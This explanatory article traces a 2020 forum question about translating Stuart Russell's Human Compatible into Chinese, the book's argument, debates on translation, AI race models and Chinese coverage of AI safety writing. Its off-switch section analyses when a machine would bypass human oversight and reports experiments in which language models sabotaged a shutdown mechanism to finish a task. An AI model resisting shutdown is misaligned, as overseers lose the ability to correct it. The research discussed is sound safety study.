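# The 2020 call for a Chinese translation of Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

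## The question, the book and the first answers

*Human Compatible* is a 2019 book for general readers by Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that the usual way of building artificial intelligence grows more dangerous as the machines grow more capable, and proposes a different one. On 9 October 2020, a user called mako yass posted a short question about the book on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk. China seemed serious about investing in AI, mako yass wrote, so it might matter a good deal whether Chinese readers had access to Russell's work on AI alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want). Yet there seemed to be no Chinese translation. Mako yass suggested that perhaps nobody needed one, if the most influential people in the field there all read English, but otherwise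 asked what stood in the way and what should be done.

Readers may credit the post by mistake to Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, who neither wrote it nor appears in the archived thread.

### What the book argues

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, and the book explains the centre's work to outsiders. It went on sale in English on 8 October 2019, the date of CHAI's announcement, *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), and a year and a day before mako yass asked the question. A UK reissue with a new afterword came out on 28 September 2023, according to CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023). Russell was criticising his own field. He co-wrote its standard textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use. In *Progress Report*, CHAI's account of its first four years, Russell (2020) says the book's two goals are to make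 the public aware of the risks without sensationalism and to move safety research from the edge of AI to the middle.

The book criticises what Russell calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective, assume it is complete and correct, and build a machine that optimises it. A route planner takes a cost function and finds the route that minimises it. A reinforcement learning system takes a reward function and learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward over time. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that much of economics, statistics and control theory works the same way, and traces the underlying idea to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and take the end as given.

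This works in Go, because the rules define winning. Outside the laboratory, it is very unlikely that anyone can write down everything people care about, and a machine has no reason to protect what the objective leaves out. Russell compares this to getting three wishes from a genie, where the third wish is always to undo the first two.

A weak machine with a wrong objective is a nuisance that somebody can correct, but a capable one would have reason to resist correction, since nearly any objective is easier to achieve while the machine is running. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't assume that the machine has a survival instinct, malice or consciousness, only that it is competent and has a fixed goal. At worst, the result could be human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which writers on the subject call existential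 risk. Russell's milder, present-day example is social media, where algorithms that maximise "engagement" choose what half the planet reads. The progress report asserts, but does not demonstrate, that these algorithms have caused a drift towards political extremes. The example does show a fixed objective in ordinary commercial use.

In place of the standard model the book proposes three principles:

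1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle does nothing by itself, because uncertainty changes a machine's behaviour only when later evidence could reduce it. A machine that can never learn more about its objective can replace all the possible objectives with their average and behave exactly as a standard-model machine would. The third principle supplies the evidence, such as a person reaching for the off switch.

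### The off switch, worked through

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, puts this into a small mathematical model. A machine has one possible action. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch the machine off. The machine's payoff is the outcome's value to the person, and only the person knows that value.

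Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20.

| The machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Waiting is the best option because the person blocks the action only in the bad case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, the gain from waiting over the better of the two alternatives is the smaller of two quantities: the expected benefit lost by switching off (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected harm risked by acting at once (here 0.4 × 20 = 8). The gain here is therefore 6. Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the better alternative in this game, and it is strictly better whenever both a good and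 a bad outcome are possible.

The result also holds for a machine that is fairly confident. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, acting at once is worth +7 and waiting is worth +9, so the machine still defers, though for a gain of only 2.

All of this assumes that the person judges correctly, but suppose the person makes the wrong call with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. This is a simplification, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. With the original odds, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is better than switching off until the person is wrong about 43% of the time. With odds of 0.9 to 0.1, waiting is worth 9 − 11*e* and acting at once is worth 7, so waiting is better only while the error rate is below about 18%. The surer the machine is, the less human error it takes to make bypassing the person the better choice. Bypassing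 the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

It also assumes that the machine's uncertainty is well founded. Suppose a machine is certain that the action is worth +10. By its estimate, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth at most 10, so any chance of human error makes acting the better choice. If the true value is −20, the machine has bypassed the person who could have stopped it. Russell concedes in the progress report that a machine can still resist shutdown if it wrongly concludes it has perfect knowledge of human preferences, so the off-switch result is only a partial solution. Making the machine as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem either. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty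 made the machine more willing to accept oversight but, past a certain point, less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore have to get the amount of uncertainty roughly right, and the three principles don't include a method for doing so.

Another, less visible assumption is that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, removes it. In the paper's example, a person wants some files deleted and knows whether the computer runs the old or new version of its operating system. The machine knows only which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code scores +3 on the old system and +5 on the new. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly (−1), and new code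 on the old system crashes the computer (−5). If the machine always asks before running the code, the person, who can't see which code it is, does best by saying yes on the new system and no on the old, for an average of 1. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

So the best joint plan has the machine skip the off switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the machine fully shares the person's goals. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the obvious fixes, giving the person more information or the machine less, make the machine defer less often. Their model assumes that getting human feedback carries no penalty, a condition that earlier work had shown the original result depends on.

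In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reworked the game for a person of limited reasoning ability. They proved that the machine stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants, which a standard neural network giving a single best guess does not do. They also cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. These experiments are evidence that the coffee argument describes something that happens in real systems. They don't count against Russell's proposal, because nobody had built those models on his principles.

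*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It grants that Russell's approach is a real improvement but holds that the machine still optimises against a fixed model of human preferences, with uncertainty as a parameter. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much a person values it, and being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one at all. The objection challenges a premise that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state openly, that people act at least roughly in line with such a function. The progress report raises a related concern that the first version of the new model takes preferences to be stable, and a machine built that way might freely change what people want. Russell lists this among the open problems and describes the whole effort as in "only the first phase". The book could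 still give Chinese readers in 2020 a clear account of the problem and the beginnings of a solution.

### How a book gets translated

The suggestion that the influential people might all read English, and so not need a translation, is most plausible for researchers. CHAI was already reaching some of them. It had invited 24 Chinese participants to its 2020 workshop, and the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly research digest started by a CHAI student, came out in Mandarin as well as English. But Russell also wrote the book for general readers and policymakers, who might not read English as well as researchers do.

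Some users discussed whether a translation was wise at all. Thomas Kwa warned about bad ones, and others disagreed over China's motives. Kaj Sotala addressed the practical question, explaining that translations generally happen because a local publisher thinks the book will be worth it, buys the rights to sell it in that language and hires a translator. The publisher buys those rights from the original publisher or the author, depending on which of them kept them. The original publisher was Viking, an imprint of Penguin Publishing Group and so part of Penguin Random House, as the editor's note to Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* confirms. Penguin had a division in China and might already be working on a translation or negotiating with another Chinese publisher, so Sotala advised asking Viking before doing anything else.

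If no translation was under way, someone would have to convince a Chinese publisher that the book would sell, and Sotala didn't know what would convince one. ChristianKl suggested promising to buy 1,000 copies and give them away. This is sensible, because a publisher pays for the rights and the translator before it sells any copies, and a guaranteed order reduces that risk. But it helps only if the publisher's doubts are about sales and no publisher has already taken the book on.

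A Mandarin edition was already planned when the post appeared on 9 October 2020. In CHAI's progress report, dated 30 September, Russell announced in a passage on the centre's connections with China that *Human Compatible* would be published there in October. The stated aims of CHAI's China work were to help policymakers avoid an arms race that might push unsafe systems into use, and to encourage Chinese researchers to develop the new model. On 13 November Caroline Jeanmaire, who was working on the translation at CHAI, wrote in the thread that the Chinese publisher CITIC had released the book in October, and linked to the first chapter.

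The post did not cause the Chinese edition. CHAI had already announced the month of publication when mako yass asked why there was no translation. No publisher could have bought the rights, commissioned a translation and printed the book in the three weeks left in October.

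## Whether translating AI safety work into Chinese helps or harms

The highest-scored answer in the thread, by Thomas Kwa, warned that translating effective altruism (EA) into Chinese is hard to do well and that a poor translation carries substantial risks. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and Kwa was reporting a conversation with someone in its Hong Kong branch who followed the attempts to bring it into Chinese. Most of the answer was excerpts from an essay about EA in general that Benjamin Todd had written two and a half years earlier. Kwa connected it to mako yass's question only by claiming that the kind of AI safety people in EA work on is, like EA itself, a niche subject that suffers when retold carelessly.

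### Todd's case for waiting

Todd, who co-founded the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, had lived in China for almost a year. *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018) draws on mistakes made in Britain and the United States. Many people there still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, even though the organisation had said many times that this usually isn't the best option. Todd called the problem lock-in: a first public message is hard to correct because old articles stay online and first impressions are difficult to shift. If a wrong message takes years to correct, it is worth waiting to get it right. Todd thought the risk was especially high in China because the government might also censor the subject.

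Even single words are hard to get right in Chinese. The direct translation of "effective altruism" was 有效利他主义, and Todd objected that its word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice. He also objected that the term sounded obviously foreign and like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. (The last two characters, 主义, correspond to "-ism" and also end the Chinese words for socialism and capitalism.) The examples needed replacing too. A Chinese text might quote Mozi, who wrote around 400 BC about "universal concern" for all people, instead of the philosopher Peter Singer.

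"Existential risk" was also hard to translate. One candidate, 生存危机 ("survival crisis"), differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the zombie game series *Resident Evil*, so Todd feared that it would lack credibility. In *Existential Risk*, a 2025 survey for the SOAS China Institute in London, John Gittings gives the usual rendering as 生存风险 ("survival risk"), which shares only its first character with the game's title. But he found the term mostly in translations or summaries of foreign research, which were infrequent, so it may still seem imported to Chinese readers.

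English readers can make the opposite mistake. The official English version of a 2023 document by China's State Council calls the survival of human civilisation "an existential issue", but the Chinese adjective is 现实, which Gittings glosses as "actual" or "realistic". The passage still conveys a threat to civilisation, so Chinese officials could express the idea without the imported term.

Todd also thought the English texts were out of date. *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to EA, focused on charity and global health, while leading figures in the movement had come to see global catastrophic risks as more urgent. A direct translation would give new readers a view the movement was trying to move away from.

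Mass publicity is a poor way to spread AI safety ideas in any language, because it oversimplifies them and attracts people who engage only superficially. Someone who puts in ten times the effort and works ten times as effectively has a hundred times the impact, so finding one such person is worth more than making hundreds of people vaguely aware.

Todd proposed starting instead with personal contact, first through friends and existing members who speak the language, then through small lectures and discussion groups. Once the group had around 100 people, it could start writing materials and testing them on people it already knew, releasing them publicly only after significant testing. Todd answered the objection that nobody joins a movement they have never heard of by citing a recent survey of EA members, in which the most common way of joining was through a personal referral. One commenter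 pointed out that there had been hardly any mass media coverage of EA in recent years, so few people could have joined because of it.

### Whether the case applies to Russell's book

Kwa also quoted a sentence that favours translation, in which Todd says that any written materials a group uses should be books, academic articles and podcasts "aimed at a niche audience". *Human Compatible* only partly fits this description, since it is a book but Russell wrote it for general readers. Todd also puts books after the personal contacts and the testing.

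The rest of the case applies less strongly to Russell's book than Kwa's answer suggests. Much of the book's argument uses ideas such as objectives, rewards, probabilities and preferences, for which Chinese computer scientists and economists already had words. Russell was also the co-author of the field's standard textbook, not an unknown foreigner with a new ideology. The hundredfold calculation is about recruits to a movement, and readers of *Human Compatible* don't have to join one. An official or laboratory head gets most of what the book offers by understanding why a machine with a fixed objective might resist being switched off.

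The English edition was only a year old in 2020, so the book's age was hardly a problem. It would become one as the research moved on, because Chinese readers could mistake the three principles in the 2019 text for a finished solution.

The concern about lock-in is the one that applies best to this book. Publishers normally buy exclusive rights, so if the first Chinese edition were bad, nobody could simply publish a better one. This is a strong reason to hire an excellent translator and have experts check the text, but a much weaker reason to wait for years, unless no such people are available.

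### What Todd's critics said

David Moss made a similar distinction in a March 2018 comment on Todd's essay, writing that most of the arguments count against mass publicity and not against translation. Moss thought the complaint about outdated texts applied specifically to *Doing Good Better*, and that the remedy might be to write better English texts quickly and translate those. Moss added that small groups built on personal contact would still need something to read, and that concern for accuracy could favor translation, because a faithful translation may preserve the ideas better than asking people around the world to create their own versions.

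Todd replied that people could in principle translate texts without sharing them widely, but in practice they don't. Moss disagreed, knowing several leaders of small groups who wanted to do exactly that. But Moss accepted that the difficulty of translation was a strong argument in China's case, and so did not dispute the most relevant part of the essay. The compromise of sharing texts privately with small groups also wouldn't suit *Human Compatible*, because a commercial publisher has every reason to sell as many copies as it can.

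The best evidence came from EA's experience in German-speaking countries. Jonas Vollmer, who had led the Effective Altruism Foundation in Germany and Switzerland, strongly agreed with Todd's main points. The foundation had made early mistakes that it could have avoided fairly easily. It struggled to correct the impressions that EA was only about donating to recommended charities and that it was Singer's philosophy put into practice. Because of the second impression, many articles about EA quoted Singer's views on infanticide.

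This supports the idea of lock-in, and in a culture much closer to the English-speaking one than China's. But Vollmer attributed the problem partly to the fact that *Doing Good Better* and Singer's book were available in German while much of the more advanced material existed only in English, which left readers with little to correct the introductions. So the German case also supports translating more, if someone chooses the texts well and keeps them up to date. Vollmer warned that this takes far longer than a quick translation. Nobody knows how the German movement would have done had it waited.

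An organiser of the Czech EA movement thought waiting might not have been worth it, because people able to adapt EA to a new culture usually have other attractive options and may drift away if told to keep building connections first. Todd answered that the Czech group had in effect followed the advice, since its core members already knew the English material well, and that the organiser's account didn't show whether the public had received a distorted version of EA. The organiser still agreed that China was extremely difficult.

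A Chinese commenter living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but raised a problem with the alternative, person-to-person outreach. As far as the commenter knew, the Chinese government closely watches recruitment by foreign social movements. Missionary friends had reported about ten years earlier that police monitored and sometimes harassed their gatherings, which they kept below 20 people. This is second-hand and may not apply to EA. If it does, person-to-person outreach could be riskier in China than a book from a Chinese publisher. The commenter also suggested having professional translators prepare a small set of core texts, because ideas don't easily stick without something written, though the first recruits would probably be students and professionals who read English anyway.

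On 18 January 2022 Todd revisited the essay and favoured expansion more than before. Todd now thought it might have been too negative about smaller, culturally closer countries, and regretted not stressing that reaching new languages is very important. Todd still recommended building a capable team of native speakers before investing heavily, and praised the Tianxia Fellowship in China as an example. The concession was mostly about other countries, since Todd still considered the original arguments important and underappreciated for China, Russia and the Arabic-speaking world. The funder Open Philanthropy went further and set up a programme to translate AI safety material, as its *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program* describes.

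### Would a state that wants power care about alignment?

A good translation would achieve little if powerful readers had no reason to act on it. Stuart Anderson raised this doubt in a now-deleted answer, whose content is known only from the replies. One commenter quotes his claim that "Any AI they create will be shaped by their values" and asks why anyone should assume that China can simply solve the alignment problem. This is a good question, because the claim assumes that whoever builds an AI can also control it.

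The users purge and ChristianKl offered readings of what Anderson had meant, and mako yass took up the possibility that a state intent on capability would have no interest in alignment. If that was the point, mako yass wrote, it was mistaken. The argument runs as follows:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. An AGI aligned with nobody doesn't add to its builder's capabilities, because it is a new enemy.
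2. Creating one is therefore in no party's interests, including the builder's.
3. A successful military power that understood this wouldn't build one, just as it wouldn't want a bridge that might fall down.
4. Russell's book could bring about that understanding.
5. An AGI aligned with a few living people would generally turn out better than one aligned with nobody, because people have enough in common.

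Mako yass concluded that people should promote alignment theory to every party. The argument assumes only that China's leaders would prefer not to lose control of their own machine, not that they are benevolent.

The claim about an AGI aligned with a few people is the most disputable. Mako yass defended it by saying that people's values would be less crass and parochial if they thought them through. This supports the claim only if the AGI follows the values its owners would reach on reflection, rather than the orders they give. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that states and leaders will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Permanent control by a small group could itself be an existential catastrophe, though an AGI aligned with nobody might leave no one alive.

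A different weakness of the bridge comparison is that the bridge only "might" fall down, and an army with an enemy close behind may well cross it anyway. A state can rarely be sure whether an AGI will be safe or hostile, so it has to choose how much risk to take, and a state that fears a rival's victory may accept a lot of risk.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each of two states either races or pauses to make its system safe. There is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hits both states if the eventual winner raced, and no chance if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and in a winner-takes-all contest a safe loss is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* is how bad a state thinks losing control would be.

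Suppose that the two states are evenly matched and fairly sure that the technology is possible. A state that races while its rival pauses then wins about 82% of the time instead of 50%. The formulas give these expected values:

| *C* | Rival pauses: pause | Rival pauses: race | Rival races: pause | Rival races: race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race either way |
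| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause either way |

When *C* is 5, a state thinks losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good. It accepts mako yass's point about the new enemy, and it would pause if its rival did. But if it expects the rival to race, it races too, because pausing alone would probably mean defeat and would still leave it exposed to a catastrophe caused by the rival's system. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", and with these settings it covers values of *C* from about 1.6 to 8.9. Below that range is what they call "Preemption", where both states race, and above it both pause.

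A state that is behind is harder to persuade. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and *C* is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever happens, while the other state does best to race and try to overtake it.

People in a laboratory seem to respond to their position in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe moves earned more immediately and brought faster progress, but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option. However, the setback affected only that player, whereas an AGI that escaped control would also harm the loser, so the experiment left out the main reason to hold back.

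In February 2026 Russell told the news agency AFP that the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the dangers of superintelligent systems but are still in an "arms race", according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Russell believes that each of them "wants to disarm" but can't do so alone because investors would fire them, the Visayan Daily Star reported from the same interview. This is Russell's opinion of other people's motives. If it's right, these executives already know what a book would tell them about the danger, and need some assurance that their competitors will stop too.

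None of this is unique to China. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and they judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They also expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of the danger to dismiss it as science fiction.

A translation could change that. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the cost they perceive, and a persuasive book can raise it. In their model, raising the perceived cost, *C*, from 1 to 5 for both states turns an unavoidable race into one they could avoid if they trusted each other. If only one state is persuaded, the other still races, and the persuaded state does best to race too. So mako yass was right to want alignment theory promoted to every party, though in the model each government also needs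 reason to believe that the other has taken the argument seriously.

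## The Chinese edition and later translations

CITIC published *Human Compatible* in 2020 as AI新生, which means roughly "AI: New Life" or "AI Reborn". Neither "human" nor "compatible" is in the title, and someone who saw only the title might expect an optimistic book about technology. Most other publishers chose titles closer to Russell's subject. The Korean title is about how to make an AI that coexists with people, and the Turkish and Ukrainian subtitles both mention the problem of control, as CHAI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) shows. The exception is Nobuhiko Matsui's 2021 Japanese translation, which has the same title as the Chinese edition.

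CHAI's list names the translators of those four editions but leaves out the Chinese edition. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) does count Chinese among five new translations, but it does not give a translator or subtitle, or mention a preface for Chinese readers. CITIC's sales and the public's response to the book are unknown. There also seems to be no line-by-line comparison of the Chinese and English texts, which would be needed to find out whether CITIC cut or altered any passages. It is therefore impossible to say whether Kwa's fear of a bad translation came true.

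### Endorsements and helpers

Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, two prominent Chinese AI scientists at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), endorsed the translation. BAAI is a non-profit research organisation and one of the country's top AI laboratories. Huang also sat on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy. Zhang, BAAI's chair, later discussed the book and the safety of AGI with Russell at one of China's most prestigious AI conferences.

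The date of the endorsements is uncertain. Kwan Yee Ng, a research analyst at Concordia AI (安远AI), which promotes AI safety with a focus on China, said in a February 2022 talk that they were made in 2021. But the book came out in October 2020, and publishers usually collect endorsements beforehand to print on the cover. Either Huang and Zhang recommended the book some months after it appeared, or Ng's date was slightly wrong.

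The year of the endorsements makes little difference to their value as evidence. Two leading figures in Chinese AI endorsed a book that argues their field has the wrong foundations. We can't tell from this which of Russell's arguments they accepted, or whether they needed a Chinese text to follow them. Ng added that, despite this support, many Chinese safety researchers worked on making systems reliable or understanding their inner workings, rather than on how to specify a goal, the book's main concern.

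Russell had other ways to reach influential people in China. He spoke about autonomous weapons at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in June 2020, and he joined the academic committee of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University. The 2022 progress report explains this outreach, including the book, with the remark that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". The influence of the Chinese edition would be hard to separate from that of Russell's talks and contacts.

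CITIC and CHAI had some help with the translation. In a notice on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, a user called gpcn wrote that a growing group of people had helped to support the Chinese versions of *Human Compatible* and of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. People in this group have careers that combine China and "global priorities", meaning the problems that EA considers most important. The user doesn't say whether the support was money, introductions or checking the text.

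Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, did this kind of work. He wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter and was advising several AI authors on publishing in China, according to *Brian Tse*, his profile on the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) website. The profile doesn't name the authors, so it doesn't show whether Russell was one of them.

The Chinese title of *The Precipice* is 危崖, "perilous cliff". This avoids the difficulty Todd had found with "existential risk", because readers can understand it without learning an imported term. Todd's caution still had supporters after both books were out. According to the notice, gpcn thought it wise to keep avoiding broad, careless outreach, while some members of the group planned more translations. A commercial book fits this policy even though it can reach a large public, because it has an editor, a paid translator and several hundred pages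 to explain its ideas.

### From books to courses

A reader whom Russell convinced would next need to find out what alignment researchers do, but little was available in Chinese. Xiaohu Zhu produced the Chinese version of the *Alignment Newsletter*, and by 2022 the translations were going straight onto the newsletter's English website. That was convenient for regular readers, but a Chinese student who had never heard of the newsletter was unlikely to look there. The newsletter also summarized the latest papers, which made it a poor introduction to the field.

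In the 2022 EA Forum question *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a user called jskatt asked whether AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course in English, had a Mandarin equivalent, and whether someone could translate the curriculum. Jskatt doubted that many people in China could use the English version.

One user argued that the course should come well before any general introduction to EA, because a reader of a translated careers guide has to want to do good, then like EA's ideas, then conclude that alignment is important, and then ask where to start. Some readers drop out at each step, and those who reach the end would find few structured ways, if any, to learn the subject in Mandarin. The same reasoning supports translating Russell's book over the general EA texts that Todd discussed, since the book starts at the third step. Another user shared Todd's worry about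 censorship.

The closest thing to a course that anyone offered jskatt was a lecture series Concordia had just finished. Ng described it as the first on AI alignment in China. The speakers were Rohin Shah, Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Paul Christiano, Brian Christian and Jacob Steinhardt, all of whom worked in Britain or the United States. Concordia translated several alignment texts to publicise the lectures. This was close to what Todd had recommended, since a small team of Chinese speakers chose the texts and the audience could question the researchers. The number of people who attended the lectures or read the translations is unknown.

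Translation work continued after this. The CV of Zhonghao He, a Concordia affiliate, lists a Chinese version of a review of alignment research and, as work in progress, translations of technical papers on AI safety (He, 2025). Readership figures are rare, but the CV reports 3,000 reads on Chinese social media for a clarification about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk.

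Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* later came out in Chinese from Hunan Science & Technology Press. It was the only winner in the "new knowledge" category for imported books at a Chinese prize ceremony, according to CHAI's *"The Alignment Problem" Wins Xingdu Book Award* (2024). So at least one Chinese jury preferred a book about alignment to other foreign books, but the prize, like Huang's and Zhang's endorsements, doesn't show how well a book sold.

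Chinese institutions were also involved in related work. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge edited the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*. Its first volume includes the World Health Organization's guidance on contact-tracing apps for COVID-19, a very different subject from the control of superintelligent machines. By 2026 Chinese readers no longer depended on translations to read about superintelligence. Fudan University's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) announced a book by Yang Qingfeng on the risks of superintelligence and possible responses to them, which may all prove ineffective, according to a recommendation of the book.

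*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a sceptical post on LessWrong, suggests that hardly any of this reached people in China. Its author looked through the Chinese forums on EA and AI safety and found that most users were expatriates or lived outside China, and that most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. If so, translators were working mostly for people who could have read the originals. But users of these forums are an unrepresentative sample, because they don't include people who buy a CITIC book in Chengdu or read a technology account on the messaging app WeChat without ever visiting the forums.

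### How Chinese media retold *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a forecast that no publisher prepared for China, provides much better evidence about readers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released it in English at the start of April 2025. It describes a race to superintelligence between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In one ending, AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, a small American committee aligns its AI just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

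jeanne_ and eeeee (2025), in *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs for discussion of the forecast, and used an AI research tool to find more. They concentrated on 4 to 7 April and analysed nine items in detail. It was a small sample from a few days, so it can show how people retold the forecast but not how common each way of retelling it was.

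Many of the writers had removed China from the story. The most prominent article, by the WeChat account 新智元 (AI Era), also ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, a state-run news site. Its timeline of the forecast had no reference to China. Another blogger kept the forecast's line for mid-2026, "China fully awakens", and joked that this had already happened. A third, Liu Wei, covered the parts where Chinese spies steal an American model and a Chinese AI betrays its makers, but called China 东大, "East Big". Liu's blog is on WordPress, which is difficult to run from inside China, so jeanne_ and eeeee wondered whether Liu lived abroad.

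Four of the items came with view counts:

| Item | Views | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|
| Question thread on Zhihu, a site like Quora | 155,480 | Users argued openly about the race, and many complained of anti-China bias |
| Subtitled podcast excerpt on the video site Bilibili | 844 | Ended before the section on racing China |
| Video summary on Bilibili | 105 | Kept most of the early scenes but skipped protests against the Chinese government |
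| Blog post calling the forecast science fiction | 24 | Covered the race, the theft and Taiwan |

The most faithful retelling had the fewest viewers. Presenting the whole forecast as fiction apparently allowed its author to write about Taiwan. The only full Chinese translation that jeanne_ and eeeee found was a machine translation by Google's Gemini 2.5, which had 105 views. On Zhihu, tens of thousands of people at least looked at a frank discussion, and many participants seemed to have read the forecast in English. This partly supports mako yass's suggestion that the people who matter don't need a translation, at least if they are technically minded.

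Several Chinese writers covering the forecast said it had 76 pages, although it has 71, which suggests that they were copying from one another. That error is harmless, but a wrong first account of what alignment means would spread in the same way, which is the danger Todd called lock-in.

It is less clear who did the censoring. Anyone in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, even though it describes a coup against the Communist Party. From this, jeanne_ and eeeee infer that the authorities had not ordered the cuts and that writers were probably censoring themselves to protect their accounts. That explanation is plausible for the missing references to China but weaker for the podcast, where they suspect that the uploader was avoiding geopolitics and misalignment. The 46-minute excerpt contains the first four sections, in order, of a three-hour conversation, so the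 uploader may just have stopped there.

They also suggest watching censorship for clues to the government's thinking. If China's leaders came to see AGI as a matter of national security, one would expect them to block foreign forecasts more consistently, allow less variety in domestic discussion and put out an official line. Free circulation could mean that they don't yet see AGI that way. But jeanne_ and eeeee attribute free circulation to low readership and to Chinese censors' focus on material that could mobilise crowds. An unblocked website is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't favour either.

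A larger study a year later makes obscurity a less likely reason. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western texts: *AI 2027*; *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI; *Superintelligence Strategy*, on how states might deter one another from building superintelligence; and *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the dangers of powerful AI. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, estimates that coverage of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay probably had more than a million readers each, and that coverage of the other two probably had hundreds of thousands. All four originals still appeared to be freely accessible in China.

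These figures are estimates from view counts, and a view may last three seconds. Duff also describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, partly because 85% of the sources were neutral. Neutral here means only that the writer took no position, so a hurried summary written to attract clicks would count as neutral. Even so, a million views is far more than the 3,000 reads of He's clarification. Those views came without deliberate outreach, and Duff concludes that Western writers on AI safety have more influence in China than they may realise.

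The cuts continued in Duff's sources, only 43% of which mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four texts. The share was 60% for *AI 2027*, whose plot is mostly about that race, and 18% for Amodei's essay. A recruitment firm translated "CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) in the essay as "large state entities". Wall Street News, a large Chinese financial news service, published an almost complete translation that left out the paragraph singling out the party as a threat. Like jeanne_ and eeeee, Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these choices, and adds that their readers may care more about technology than about geopolitics.

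The translations mostly kept the warnings about losing control of AI, which are the part closest to Russell's book. They often left out passages on how American writers see China. This omission matters little to someone trying to understand alignment, but it matters more to an official trying to judge whether the United States would slow down if China did, because the missing passages are about the rivalry between the two countries.

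## What Chinese researchers have said about AI risk

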